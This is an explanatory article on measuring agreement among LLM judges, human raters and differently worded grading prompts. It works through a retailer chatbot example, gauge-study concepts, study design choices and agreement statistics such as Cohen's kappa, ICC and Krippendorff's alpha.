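# Measuring agreement among LLM judges, human raters and differently worded evaluation prompts

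## Judges, human raters and prompt wordings as parts of one measurement

An LLM judge is a large language model (a program trained to generate text) that grades the output of another AI system. Developers use LLM judges when the output has no answer key. Software can check a sum or test a piece of code, but a grader has to read a summary to judge whether it is clear, or a reply to an annoyed customer to judge whether it is good enough. People did this work first and still do some of it, but language models now do a large part because they cost less and work faster. A second person, a second model, or the same model with a reworded instruction may give a different verdict. Researchers study agreement among graders to learn how large these differences are, where they come from, and how much they should change the conclusions drawn from the grades.

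For example, a team at a retailer might need to decide whether its chatbot's replies to questions about orders and returns are acceptable. The team has two human raters, Ana and Ben, and two language models from different developers, X and Y, to act as judges. It has also written two versions of the grading instruction. Both require a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable and give the same criteria: the reply must be correct, answer the customer's question and be polite. Version 1 gives the judge the role of an experienced customer-service manager. Version 2 gives no role, lists the criteria in a different order and mentions "unacceptable" before "acceptable". Nobody on the team thinks these differences should affect the verdicts.

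Each version is a framing, meaning one wording of the grading instruction that leaves the task, the criteria and the scale unchanged. If someone added "the reply must be under 100 words" to version 2, the judge would be grading something else, and a changed verdict would no longer count against it. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, likewise treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument.

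### Grading one reply or comparing two

The team's verdicts are pointwise, meaning the rater or judge places a single reply on a scale, which here has only two values. In pairwise grading, the rater or judge picks the better of two replies to the same message. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reprint typical instructions of both kinds in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*. In the pointwise example, the judge marks a news summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. In the pairwise example, the judge picks the better of two summaries of the same article. Some pairwise instructions allow a tie, and some split ties into "both good" and "both bad".

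The choice between pairwise and pointwise grading depends on the decision. With pairwise grading, the retailer could learn whether this month's chatbot beats last month's, but not whether either is fit for customers, since both could be bad. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, because n systems make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six systems and 190 for twenty. Pointwise grading avoids this growth, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that it can miss small differences between two answers, and that its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when someone replaces the judge.

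That paper also introduced model judging as a systematic method, though other groups were working on the idea at the same time and Zheng and colleagues had already tried it in a blog post. For the paper, they had six models answer 80 two-part questions and collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, most of them graduate students. They then measured how often GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the time, picked the same winner as a person. They reported agreement of over 80%, about the level that people reached with one another. On the first part of the questions, leaving ties out, GPT-4 matched human votes 85% of the time and humans matched each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, where random voting would give 33%. These results describe a model several generations old on one set of questions, and they are no evidence for any judge a team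 would choose today. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, call model judging a standard approach for dialogue, summarization, coding and safety. But according to *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), evaluators rarely examine systematically how reliable a particular combination of judge model, criteria and prompt template is.

### Appraisers, from the factory to the chatbot

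Factories had a version of this problem long before language models existed. When two inspectors measure the same gasket and get different results, someone has to find out whether the difference comes from the gasket, the gauge or the inspectors. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors each once had their own rules for how suppliers should do this. In 1990 they agreed to develop a common manual and distribute it through the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), according to the foreword to the third edition, *Measurement Systems Analysis* (AIAG, 2002). The word "appraiser" comes from this manual, where it means the person using the gauge. In the studies it describes, several appraisers each measure the same parts several times.

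The fourth edition of AIAG's *Measurement Systems Analysis* (2010) distinguishes two kinds of variation in measurements. Repeatability is high when one appraiser gets similar results measuring the same part repeatedly with the same instrument under fixed conditions. Reproducibility is high when different appraisers' average measurements of the same part are similar.

The operator matters less when equipment is automated, so AIAG widens reproducibility to cover differences between measurement conditions in general. The statistical software company SAS similarly defines "operator" in its gauge-study glossary to include any condition that affects the measurement, such as a set-up procedure. For a language model, the grading instruction is the set-up procedure. Gu and colleagues write the evaluation as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where the model P produces the verdict E from the item x combined with the context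 C, usually a prompt template. Changing C can change the verdict even when the model and the item stay the same.

An appraiser is either a human rater or a judge under a given framing. Judge X under two framings counts as two appraisers, so the retailer's team has six: Ana, Ben, X1, X2, Y1 and Y2. Counting each framing separately lets the team see the effect of the wording, which an average over both framings would hide.

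It does not make six independent opinions, because X1 and X2 are the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats the prompt variants of one judge as repeated measurements of a single underlying quantity, each distorted in its own way, which seems right. Even X and Y may be less independent than they look, since models from different developers learn from overlapping text. Ba and colleagues, who explicitly apply gauge studies to model judges, warn that several judges may agree for the same wrong reason. Their changes to the judging conditions also go beyond the definition of a framing, because they include a stricter rubric (the written grading criteria), which may rightly change the verdict.

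### Four kinds of agreement

When the measurement is a pass or a fail, AIAG compares each appraiser with itself, with the other appraisers, and with a reference decision for each part. Model judges call for one more comparison, since the same judge can work under another wording. That leaves the team with four questions:

1. Does an appraiser agree with itself when it grades the same reply again?
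2. Does it agree with other appraisers?
3. Does a judge agree with itself under another wording?
4. Does an appraiser agree with the truth?

The answers can differ, as these invented ratings show. Ana and X1 each grade eight replies twice, and X2 and Y1 each grade the same replies once. "Yes" means acceptable. The gold label is the rating that the team accepts as correct. Here, senior staff decided it by checking each reply against the company's records.

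| Reply | Gold label | Ana, first pass | Ana, second pass | X1, first pass | X1, second pass | X2 | Y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
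| 7 | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |

X1 gives the same verdict each time on all 8 replies, and it agrees with Y1 on 7. It agrees with X2, the same judge under the other wording, on only 5. It matches the gold label on 4, the average expected from coin tosses. Ana is less consistent and repeats her verdict on 6 of the 8, but each of her passes matches the gold label on 7.

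Suppose that replies 4, 5 and 6 are long, courteous and wrong about the deadline for returns. Both judges accept all three under version 1, so much of the agreement between X and Y comes from making the same mistakes. The wording also changes what the team would report to its managers. X1 rates 75% of replies acceptable and X2 rates 38%, while the gold labels give 50%. Most teams start without gold labels. Without them, X1 would look like the best appraiser in the table and Ana would look like the one who needs retraining.

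An LLM judge can give different verdicts on two identical requests because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) isolated this effect by changing only the random seed, the number that starts off the random choices. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had one judge grade 200 answers per task ten times over. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between models next to each other in the ranking, so it matters more when comparing models with similar scores.

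Agreement between appraisers has two sides, order and level. Two appraisers can put a set of essays in the same order while one of them marks every essay a point lower, a difference known as severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring with more than 100,000 scored events, the judges' correlations all fell between .47 and .56. Correlation ignores level, and the largest effect in the audit was one of level. (Coefficients that put a number on agreement differ in what they ignore, and the choice among them matters for this reason.)

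Repeating a request cannot reveal the effect of wording, because every repeat uses the same wording. Kishore illustrates this with simulated ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. Repeats with the same model and prompt agreed almost perfectly, at .91 to .94 on a coefficient with a maximum of 1, but the average score ranged from 2.47 to 3.04 across four wordings of the same rubric. Kishore chose the sizes of these effects, so the example shows that repeats can agree closely even when wording changes the scores, but not how often this happens.

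Comparisons across repeats, appraisers and wordings concern reliability, which is how consistent ratings are across conditions that shouldn't matter. The comparison with the truth concerns validity, which is how well ratings capture the quality they are meant to capture. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The thermometer is reliable but wrong, as is appraiser X1.

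Poor reliability does limit validity. Ana changed her verdict on replies 3 and 6 between passes, and since each reply has one gold label, one verdict in each pair must be wrong. That makes at least 2 errors in her 16 verdicts, so she could average at most 7 out of 8 per pass. She did average 7, whereas X1 got only 4, although its reliability would have allowed 8.

Gauge studies can overstate how closely consistency and correctness go together. In AIAG's worked example, three appraisers each judge 50 parts three times. On 39 parts, all nine decisions agreed with each other and with the reference. The other 11 parts were all close to a limit of the permitted size. Consistency was therefore a good guide to correctness, and disagreement marked the borderline cases. The table of chatbot replies breaks this pattern, since X1 is entirely consistent on replies that it gets wrong. In 2023, Zheng and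 colleagues found that adding three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped from 65% to 77.5%, but they cautioned that high consistency might not mean high accuracy.

AIAG calls the true value unknowable even for a machined part and uses a reference value instead, normally from a more precise instrument. No such instrument exists for politeness or clarity, so the reference has to come from experts, who are themselves appraisers and can be wrong.

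### The judge's wording and the chatbot's wording

In an evaluation like the retailer's, "the prompt" can mean two different texts, which people easily confuse because both affect the final score. One is the text the chatbot receives, which consists of the customer's message and the company's standing instructions on tone and policy. The other is the grading instruction the judge receives, and only this one is a framing.

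Rewording the chatbot's prompt produces new replies. If the team tells the chatbot to be brief and the share of acceptable replies then drops from 60% to 45%, the chatbot may well have become worse, and the judge may have graded the replies correctly. Rewording the judge's prompt leaves every reply as it was, so a drop of the same size can only come from the grading. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter treats these as separate sources of variation, listing the tested model's sensitivity to its prompt under one heading and disagreement among human annotators and judges under another. It notes that the remedy depends on which source dominates, because adding test questions does not reduce rater disagreement.

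The team can separate the effect of the grading instruction from the chatbot's own variation by generating the chatbot's replies once, saving them, and giving the same text to Ana, Ben and both judges under both framings. If the chatbot instead writes a new reply each time a judge grades it, any difference between X1 and X2 mixes the two effects, and no later calculation on those ratings alone can separate them.

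## Designing the study: items, scale, instructions and repeats

After saving its chatbot's replies, the retailer's team has to decide which to include, who will grade them and how many times, what question to ask, and how much two versions of the instruction may differ. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix, because the team can't calculate a comparison without the ratings it requires.

### Which items to grade

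A random sample of answers may consist mostly of easy cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had judges mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer provided. They tested 60 versions of the judge, combining ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. All 60 gave the same verdict on 429 of the answers. On the 47 answers with the most disagreement, two versions that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

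Choosing hard items, by contrast, lowers measured agreement. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges picked the better of two responses. Pairs of judges agreed 74.0% of the time across all 50,013 items, but only 49.8% of the time on the 11,524 items where at least a third of the judges chose the less popular response. Both figures are correct for their own sets of items. The retailer's team can use a random sample for the rates it will report, and keep a separate, labelled set of borderline replies to find out why its appraisers disagree.

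### Who grades what

In a crossed design, every appraiser grades every item, so each judge grades every reply under every framing. With 200 replies, two judges, two framings and two repeats, the team needs 1,600 judge ratings. Ana and Ben read only one version of the instruction because, if they read both, they would remember the first while working with the second.

Crossing lets the team separate the effects of judge, wording and reply. Suppose X graded the first 100 replies and Y the other 100, and X accepted 70% and Y 55%. Y may be stricter, or the second batch may be worse. Assigning the replies at random would make the batches alike on average, so the team could compare the judges' strictness, but it still couldn't tell whether X and Y agree about any particular reply. If both judges graded every reply, but X used only version 1 and Y only version 2, any difference between their ratings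 could come from the judge or from the wording. With all four combinations, the team can see whether Y is stricter, whether version 2 leads to stricter ratings, whether version 2 affects one judge more than the other, and whether particular replies get different ratings from the two judges or under the two wordings.

Not every rater has to grade every reply. Human time is expensive, so Ana and Ben might grade only 60 of the 200 replies, chosen at random. They should both grade the same 60, because if each graded a different 60, the team would have human ratings for twice as many replies but couldn't measure how often two people agree.

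A few missing ratings also affect the results little if they are missing at random. When Kishore deleted 3% of 7,200 simulated judge ratings at random, the estimated contributions of responses, wordings and models barely changed. In real studies, missing ratings often come from one judge or one kind of item, and losing them can change the results.

### Repeats and blind grading

Each combination of appraiser and item is a cell, and each judge's cell needs at least two ratings. Suppose X2 rejects a reply that X1, Y1 and Y2 accept. X2 may react to that reply in the same way every time, or it may have produced an unlucky "no" that it would not repeat. A single rating fits both explanations. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of how small a difference between systems LLM judges can detect, makes this point in algebra: with one run, the term for a judge's particular reaction to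 an answer merges with the term for random noise. Anand collected three runs per cell. (How many repeats a routine evaluation should buy, once the team knows the size of the noise, is a separate calculation.)

Every repeat has to be a new request with identical text and no earlier verdict in the conversation. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the choice of words, would make repeats agree better, but Kishore points out that it doesn't reduce differences between wordings or models. It makes most sense to run the study at the temperature the team will use afterwards.

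Repeats are harder with human raters, because Ana may recognise a reply and remember her verdict. The team can give her some of the replies again after a week or two, mixed with new ones and without her earlier ratings. She'll probably still remember a few, so her measured repeatability may be slightly too high.

Ana and Ben must not see each other's verdicts or the judges'. If Ana knows that X accepted a reply, her agreement with X partly measures her willingness to defer to X. Anand took this precaution in a side study in which models recorded what each research paper disclosed about its evaluation. A person then coded 30 of the papers without seeing the models' answers or the passages they quoted. The 88% agreement between person and model therefore can't come from the person accepting the model's suggestions. Ana and Ben can discuss their disagreements once the team has locked the ratings.

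### The question and the scale

Whether judges score one answer or compare two affects how much they disagree. Anand had judges score systems from 0 to 5, and also had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline. On MT-Bench questions scored from 0 to 5, the judges disagreed about the systems' relative merits by about as much as the systems themselves differed. This disagreement almost disappeared in the pairwise test, but that test was small. It also introduced a bias toward the answer shown first, with the same system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. A team that grades in pairs should therefore show each pair in both orders.

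For pointwise grading, the team also has to choose a range. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales. The students used the scales in random order, with the items shuffled each time. Both students and models could give fractional scores, so the scales differed in range but not in how fine a distinction they allowed.

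Li and colleagues then used an intraclass correlation (ICC) to compare the students' average score for each item with the judges' average. The ICC is 1 only when the two sets of scores are identical, and it falls if the items are in a different order or one set of scores is higher overall.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | .853 | .805 | .840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | .905 | .878 | .928 |
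| Toxicity | .862 | .832 | .834 |
| Moral choices | .891 | .843 | .857 |
| News summaries | .582 | .463 | .567 |
| Truthfulness | .565 | .404 | .476 |
| Open-ended chat | .517 | .570 | .470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks, but it led 0–100 by only .013 and was the outright best scale for just three of the six judges. On open-ended chat, which is closest to the retailer's task, 0–10 did best. The kind of item matters far more than the scale. It also affected how well the judges agreed with one another. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of their averaged scores was .944 over all items but .573 on news summaries. A team with several kinds of item should have enough of each to report them separately.

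Vaugrante and Hagendorff got a different ranking of scales in a second experiment, where ten newer models rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Ratings on 0–1 and 0–100 were slightly closer to human ratings than those on 1–7 and −3 to 3, with an average error per sentence of 0.44 against 0.55 points on a seven-point scale. The two studies don't quite conflict, because the human raters in this one used only the 1–7 scale, whereas Li and colleagues' students changed scales along with the judges. Rounding may also explain part of the gap, because the models had to give whole numbers on the two coarser scales, and an average of ten or fifteen human ratings is usually a fraction.

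The scale from −3 to 3 caused most of the problems with toxicity ratings. Judges using it rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average, and in the worst case, changing only the scale moved a judge's average rating by 0.93. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that models treat zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. The effect shrank when a longer prompt explained what each value meant.

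Neither study supports a single best scale. The team should pick one whose points it can describe in words, try it on a few dozen of its own items, and then keep it unchanged, because ratings on different scales are not interchangeable, even from the same judge. In Li and colleagues' data, a judge's agreement with itself across the three scales averaged .958 on moral choices but .740 on open-ended chat.

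### Narrower questions

The retailer asks whether a reply is acceptable, which combines correctness, relevance and politeness. It could ask about each separately, in the hope that appraisers agree better on narrower questions. *JudgeProfile* is the largest test of this idea. Cao and colleagues asked the judges which of two responses was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, level of detail and factual accuracy. They asked each question in a separate request, once with the responses in each order.

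Judges often agreed on the attributes even when they disagreed about the winner. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, but all 19 found the same plan more specific. Pairs of judges that chose different winners agreed on attributes 85.9% of the time.

That figure depends heavily on filtering. Cao and colleagues counted an attribute comparison only if both judges gave a definite answer and repeated it after the responses changed places. Where judges had chosen different winners, about 22% of comparisons passed this test. The test was not applied to overall preferences, since each judge gave only one. With a single reading of each attribute, reported in an appendix, the advantage disappears, and judges agreed on 76.5% of attribute comparisons and 76.7% of overall preferences. When "no clear answer" was kept as a third category, agreement corrected for chance was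 lower for attributes (.425) than for overall preferences (.491).

Cao and colleagues also had seven people assess 23 pairs of responses. These raters agreed on 92.3% of attribute comparisons and 62.1% of overall preferences. But the researchers had selected the pairs, mostly because models disagreed on them, and had chosen two or three attributes for each. The raters also stated their overall preference first, which may have influenced their later answers.

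So narrower questions increase agreement mainly where each judge has a stable answer, and the increase also depends on the attribute being judged. When judges preferred different responses, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which was more harmful, but only 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. The retailer shouldn't expect separate questions to settle disputes about correctness, but they would at least show which criterion is in dispute if the team writes down how the three answers combine into a verdict.

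### Clearer criteria

Appraisers may also disagree because the criteria are vague. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, worked on codebooks, the written instructions and scoring criteria that human raters follow. One codebook defined the lowest score for a story's complexity as "very simple with no elaborate elements", which leaves raters to decide what counts as simple or elaborate.

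Ideally, a study would use experienced raters' explanations of their scores to improve its criteria, but most datasets contain only the scores. Zhang and colleagues had a reasoning model reconstruct possible explanations. The model wrote out its reasoning and scored each item 16 times, and they kept the first attempt that matched the human score. A language model then condensed some of these explanations into a step-by-step procedure. It extracted short criticisms from others and used the most typical ones to rewrite the description of each score. The new description of the lowest complexity score adds that the story "lacks depth" and has no developed elements.

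They tested the old and new codebooks with four models from different companies on eight rating tasks. Agreement with human scores rose from .316 to .361 on Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two raters order the same items. Agreement among the four judges rose from an ICC of .580 to .621. Both gains were modest, and using a second reasoning model's explanations produced smaller ones, to .341 and .607.

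Which part of the codebook was most useful to revise depended on what was being rated. For the correctness of chatbot answers, a new procedure alone raised tau from .354 to .374, while new score descriptions alone raised it to .359. For the factual consistency of news summaries, the new descriptions helped more.

With a less vague codebook, judges rating how engaging a story was agreed less with one another (.810, down from .883) but more with people (.380, up from .303). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vague codebook had let the models share a bias. On this task, a team that chose the codebook on which its judges agreed most would have chosen the one that matched people's ratings less well.

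The reconstructed explanations are guesses, since a model can give the same score as a person for different reasons. Revising the codebook changes what the judge measures, so the team has to finish revising it before writing any framings, and should test the revised codebook on replies that were not used to revise it.

### Rewordings that leave the criteria alone

Kishore gives a rule for admissible framings. The evaluator fixes the criteria first. The wordings may then differ only in features that have nothing to do with the quality being measured, such as the order of the descriptions, the role given to the judge and the output format. Two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before anyone collects data. Here is how the rule applies to the retailer's instruction:

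| Wording | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | You are an experienced customer-service manager. Is this reply acceptable or unacceptable? An acceptable reply is correct, answers the customer's question and is polite. |
| Admissible | Label this reply unacceptable or acceptable. To be acceptable, it must be polite, be correct and answer the customer's question. |
| Not admissible | Label this reply unacceptable or acceptable. To be acceptable, it must be friendly, be correct and fully answer the customer's question. |

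The third wording differs in meaning from the second, though they look similar, because a curt reply can be polite without being friendly, and "fully" rules out a reply that omits a minor detail. To find such differences, each expert can separately try to think of a reply that should pass under one wording and fail under the other. Roles need the same check, because "You are a strict auditor" suggests a higher standard than "You are a customer-service manager".

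A paraphrase that changes the criteria makes the judge look more sensitive to wording than it is, while nearly identical paraphrases make it look less sensitive. The experts should decide which paraphrases to use before the ratings come in, when nobody knows which wordings will give inconvenient answers.

Adding guidance or worked examples to a prompt changes more than its wording. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam-marking experiment, 81.3% of the judges' errors under the shortest prompt were wrong answers marked as right. Under the longest prompt, which added detailed principles and examples, the share was 52.4%, and it fell for nine of the ten models. Accuracy hardly changed. Judges averaged about 21 errors in 600 answers, so the shift amounts to a few verdicts per judge, but a team that reports a pass rate would want to know about it.

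### Output format and reasoning

Kishore counts output format among the things that shouldn't matter, and some evidence supports this. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional storytelling sways models that approve or deny requests. The measured effect was −0.8 percentage points when eight models answered in free text and −0.5 when they answered in JSON, a structured format that software can read. With a margin of error of a few points, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Format made little difference to this average effect, though individual verdicts could still have changed.

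In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the underlying judgment is stable and the final step is fragile. One of their models rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. They traced the internal computations of five open models and found components that contribute to the judgment in either format, followed by separate components that turn it into a rating or a label. However, their comparison changes the scale as well as the layout, and a 3 out of 5 doesn't clearly contradict a "No". When the instructions were paraphrased, the models mostly used the same components, except when the paraphrase renamed the prompt's field labels.

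Part of the dispute comes from the word "format", which covers several different changes. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) prints one grading prompt that replaces a true-or-false verdict with a score from 0 to 10, which is a new scale, and another that asks for the verdict before the explanation. The second prompt changes more than the layout, because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end and can't base its verdict on an explanation it hasn't written yet. A change of format is safest to treat as a framing when the permitted answers and the order of writing stay the same.

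Researchers also disagree about how much a judge gains from reasoning at length before its verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports scores of 84.45 with reasoning and 75.57 without it on a multilingual test of judges, and found that adding examples or criteria did not close the gap. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation before the verdict and found that most judges became less consistent, although a few of the strongest held steady or improved on hard items. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges of text and images, reasoning clearly helped small models but made little difference to large ones.

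By contrast, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found no effect on accuracy or leniency when they lowered the reasoning effort of their ten models. But they compared low effort with medium rather than with none, and their judges had the correct answers, which left less to reason about. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in five leading models and found almost the same agreement among them (.78 and .79, where 1 is perfect agreement). Moral questions have no answer key, so this result concerns agreement alone. Average reasoning also ranged from 33 tokens (pieces of words) per request in one model to 2,639 in another, so "reasoning on" was hardly the same condition for both.

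The benefit of reasoning seems to depend on the judge and the task. For the study's design, it's enough to treat judge X with reasoning and judge X without it as two appraisers rather than two framings, and to keep the reasoning setting fixed while comparing wordings.

### Failures during collection

Stored responses can spoil the repeats in a well-designed study. Anand sent requests through a gateway, a service that passes them on to several companies' models. The gateway stored earlier responses to save money, and for 99.8% of the repeats it initially returned the stored copy instead of calling the judge again. The measured random variation between repeats was zero, so every judge looked perfectly consistent. Anand noticed the problem because the records included each response's identifier, and the identifiers recurred. Identical text would have been weaker evidence of stored responses,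 since a judge that returns only a number will often return the same number twice.

Some of Anand's reasoning judges returned empty answers because their output limit left enough room for a score but not for the reasoning before it. An empty answer triggers no warning, so a judge can be missing from the data while the study's description still lists it. In one comparison of two grading instructions, a judge failed so often under the longer instruction that Anand had to remove it, along with 12 of the 50 items. The two instructions had then been tested with different judges and items, so Anand repeated the analysis on the 38 systems, 33 items and 8 judges that both had in common. The longer instruction still separated the systems better.

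Judges can also return answers that the team's software can't read. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that most models could include the requested JSON in their answers, but only a few consistently returned nothing else. It kept only judges that produced valid JSON at least 90% of the time. This rule selects judges partly for their formatting, and a judge that passes may still be missing up to a tenth of its ratings. If the missing ratings are mostly for long or unusual replies, the remaining ones will make the judge look better than it is.

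A trial run of perhaps twenty replies should expose most of these problems. The team can count the usable ratings for each judge and framing, look for repeated identifiers, and read some of the raw answers. It should also save the model version, the time, the exact prompt and the full response for every request, because companies update their models without notice and a repeat made a month later may come from a different version of the model.

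## Calculating agreement and reading the number

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of replies on which two appraisers gave the same verdict. It is hard to interpret alone because two appraisers would agree on some replies even if neither had read them. If Ana and X1 each passed 90% of replies at random, they would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82%.

### Cohen's kappa

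Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, sets the observed agreement against this chance level:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both appraisers kept their own pass rates but gave their verdicts independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative below it.

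The following two invented sets of 100 replies have the same number of disagreements:

| | Mostly good replies | Half good, half bad |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and human both pass | 85 | 45 |
| Both fail | 5 | 45 |
| Only the judge passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the human passes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | .90 | .90 |
| Chance agreement | .82 | .50 |
| Cohen's kappa | .44 | .80 |

In the first set, each appraiser passes 90 replies, so chance agreement is .9 × .9 + .1 × .1 = .82, and kappa is .08/.18 = .44. In the second, each passes 50, so chance agreement is .50, and kappa is .40/.50 = .80. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) points out that when both appraisers use each of two labels half the time, kappa is twice the agreement minus one. Readers can use this shortcut to check published figures.

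Rao and Callison-Burch also show that Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations (the last in its usual version, tau-b) are all equal for yes-or-no verdicts, so reporting all three provides no more evidence than reporting one. Kappa is lower than this shared value when the judge does better than chance but has a different pass rate from the human.

None of these statistics shows which way a judge errs. A judge that passes ten bad replies can have the same kappa as one that fails ten good replies, though the retailer would much prefer the second. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend publishing the four counts themselves.

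### Scores on a scale, and why correlation is not agreement

On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa penalizes a disagreement between 4 and 5 as much as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes smaller differences less. With linear weights, a two-point difference counts twice as much as a one-point difference, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much.

The intraclass correlation (ICC), which Li and colleagues used to compare scales, estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from differences between the items. It has two main versions:

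consistency = V(items) / [V(items) + V(residual)]

absolute agreement = V(items) / [V(items) + V(appraisers) + V(residual)]

V(appraisers) is the variance due to severity, and V(residual) is whatever neither items nor severity explains. The consistency version ignores severity.

Suppose a human gives five replies scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The judge is always exactly one point harsher. The estimated variances are 1.3 for items, 0.5 for appraisers and 0 for the residual, so absolute agreement is 1.3/1.8 = .72. Here are the other coefficients for the same ten scores:

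| Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −.25 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | .29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | .65 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | .68 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | .72 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| Pearson's and Spearman's correlations | 1.00 |

The correlations are perfect although the human and the judge never give the same score. If the retailer rejects every reply that scores below 3, the human rejects one of the five replies and the judge rejects three. A fixed cut-off like this requires absolute agreement. Correlation or consistency is enough when the team only wants to rank replies or chatbots and the same judge scores all of them.

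Real data show the same gap between correlation and exact agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with human ratings of legal search results on a four-point scale. GPT-4o's scores had a Spearman correlation of .73 with the human ratings, and Llama 2 70B's had .68. But GPT-4o gave the same score as the human 56% of the time, and Llama 2 only 26%. These are old models, but the gap can appear with any judge.

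Comparing rank correlation with a coefficient that also counts differences in level, such as Krippendorff's alpha, can also help diagnose a disagreement. If judges differ only in severity, the correlation will be high and alpha low. *MÖVE* had three judges from different developers score 200 answers on each of several metrics and found almost no difference between the two coefficients. On the metric with the worst agreement, alpha was .42 and the Spearman correlation was .43. The judges ranked the answers differently, so correcting for severity would have helped little.

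An ICC can describe one annotator's scores or the average of several annotators' scores, and the average is more reliable. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a reliability of .57 for a single annotator's grade (measured by alpha) and an ICC of .80 for the panel's average. The panel figure would overstate reliability in an evaluation that relied on one annotator. An ICC also depends on how much the replies differ, so the same disagreements produce a lower value when the replies are very similar.

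### Several appraisers and missing ratings

Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to any number of appraisers, provided every item has the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement. It is defined through disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. The disagreement between two labels is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, while for two scores it is usually the squared difference. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses alpha for judge scores from 1 to 5, partly because it can handle different scales and missing data. Alpha would also suit the retailer's team, since Ana and Ben graded only 60 of the 200 replies.

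When two appraisers label every item, alpha and Cohen's kappa differ slightly because alpha pools both appraisers' labels to calculate chance agreement. On the mostly good replies above, alpha is .447 and kappa is .444. The difference grows when one appraiser passes many more replies than the other. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, treats the two as equal for two appraisers with no missing ratings. For three judges giving yes-or-no verdicts on 100 items, alpha and Fleiss' kappa differ by about .001 when kappa is .6, so a report needs only one of them.

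A single coefficient for all six of the retailer's appraisers would mix quite different comparisons and hide variation that a table of pairs shows. In the eight-reply example from the start, kappa is .60 between X1 and Y1, .33 between X1 and X2, and exactly 0 between X1 and the gold labels.

| Ratings | Suitable coefficient | What to state or check |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, two appraisers | Cohen's kappa | How common each label is |
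| Ordered scores, two appraisers | Weighted kappa | Linear or quadratic weights |
| Labels, three or more appraisers | Fleiss' kappa | Equal number of ratings per item |
| Any scale, any number of appraisers, gaps allowed | Krippendorff's alpha | How it measures distance |
| Numerical scores | ICC | Consistency or absolute agreement; one appraiser or an average |
| Labels or ordered scores, one value very common | Gwet's AC1 (labels) or AC2 (ordered scores), beside kappa | A different definition of chance |

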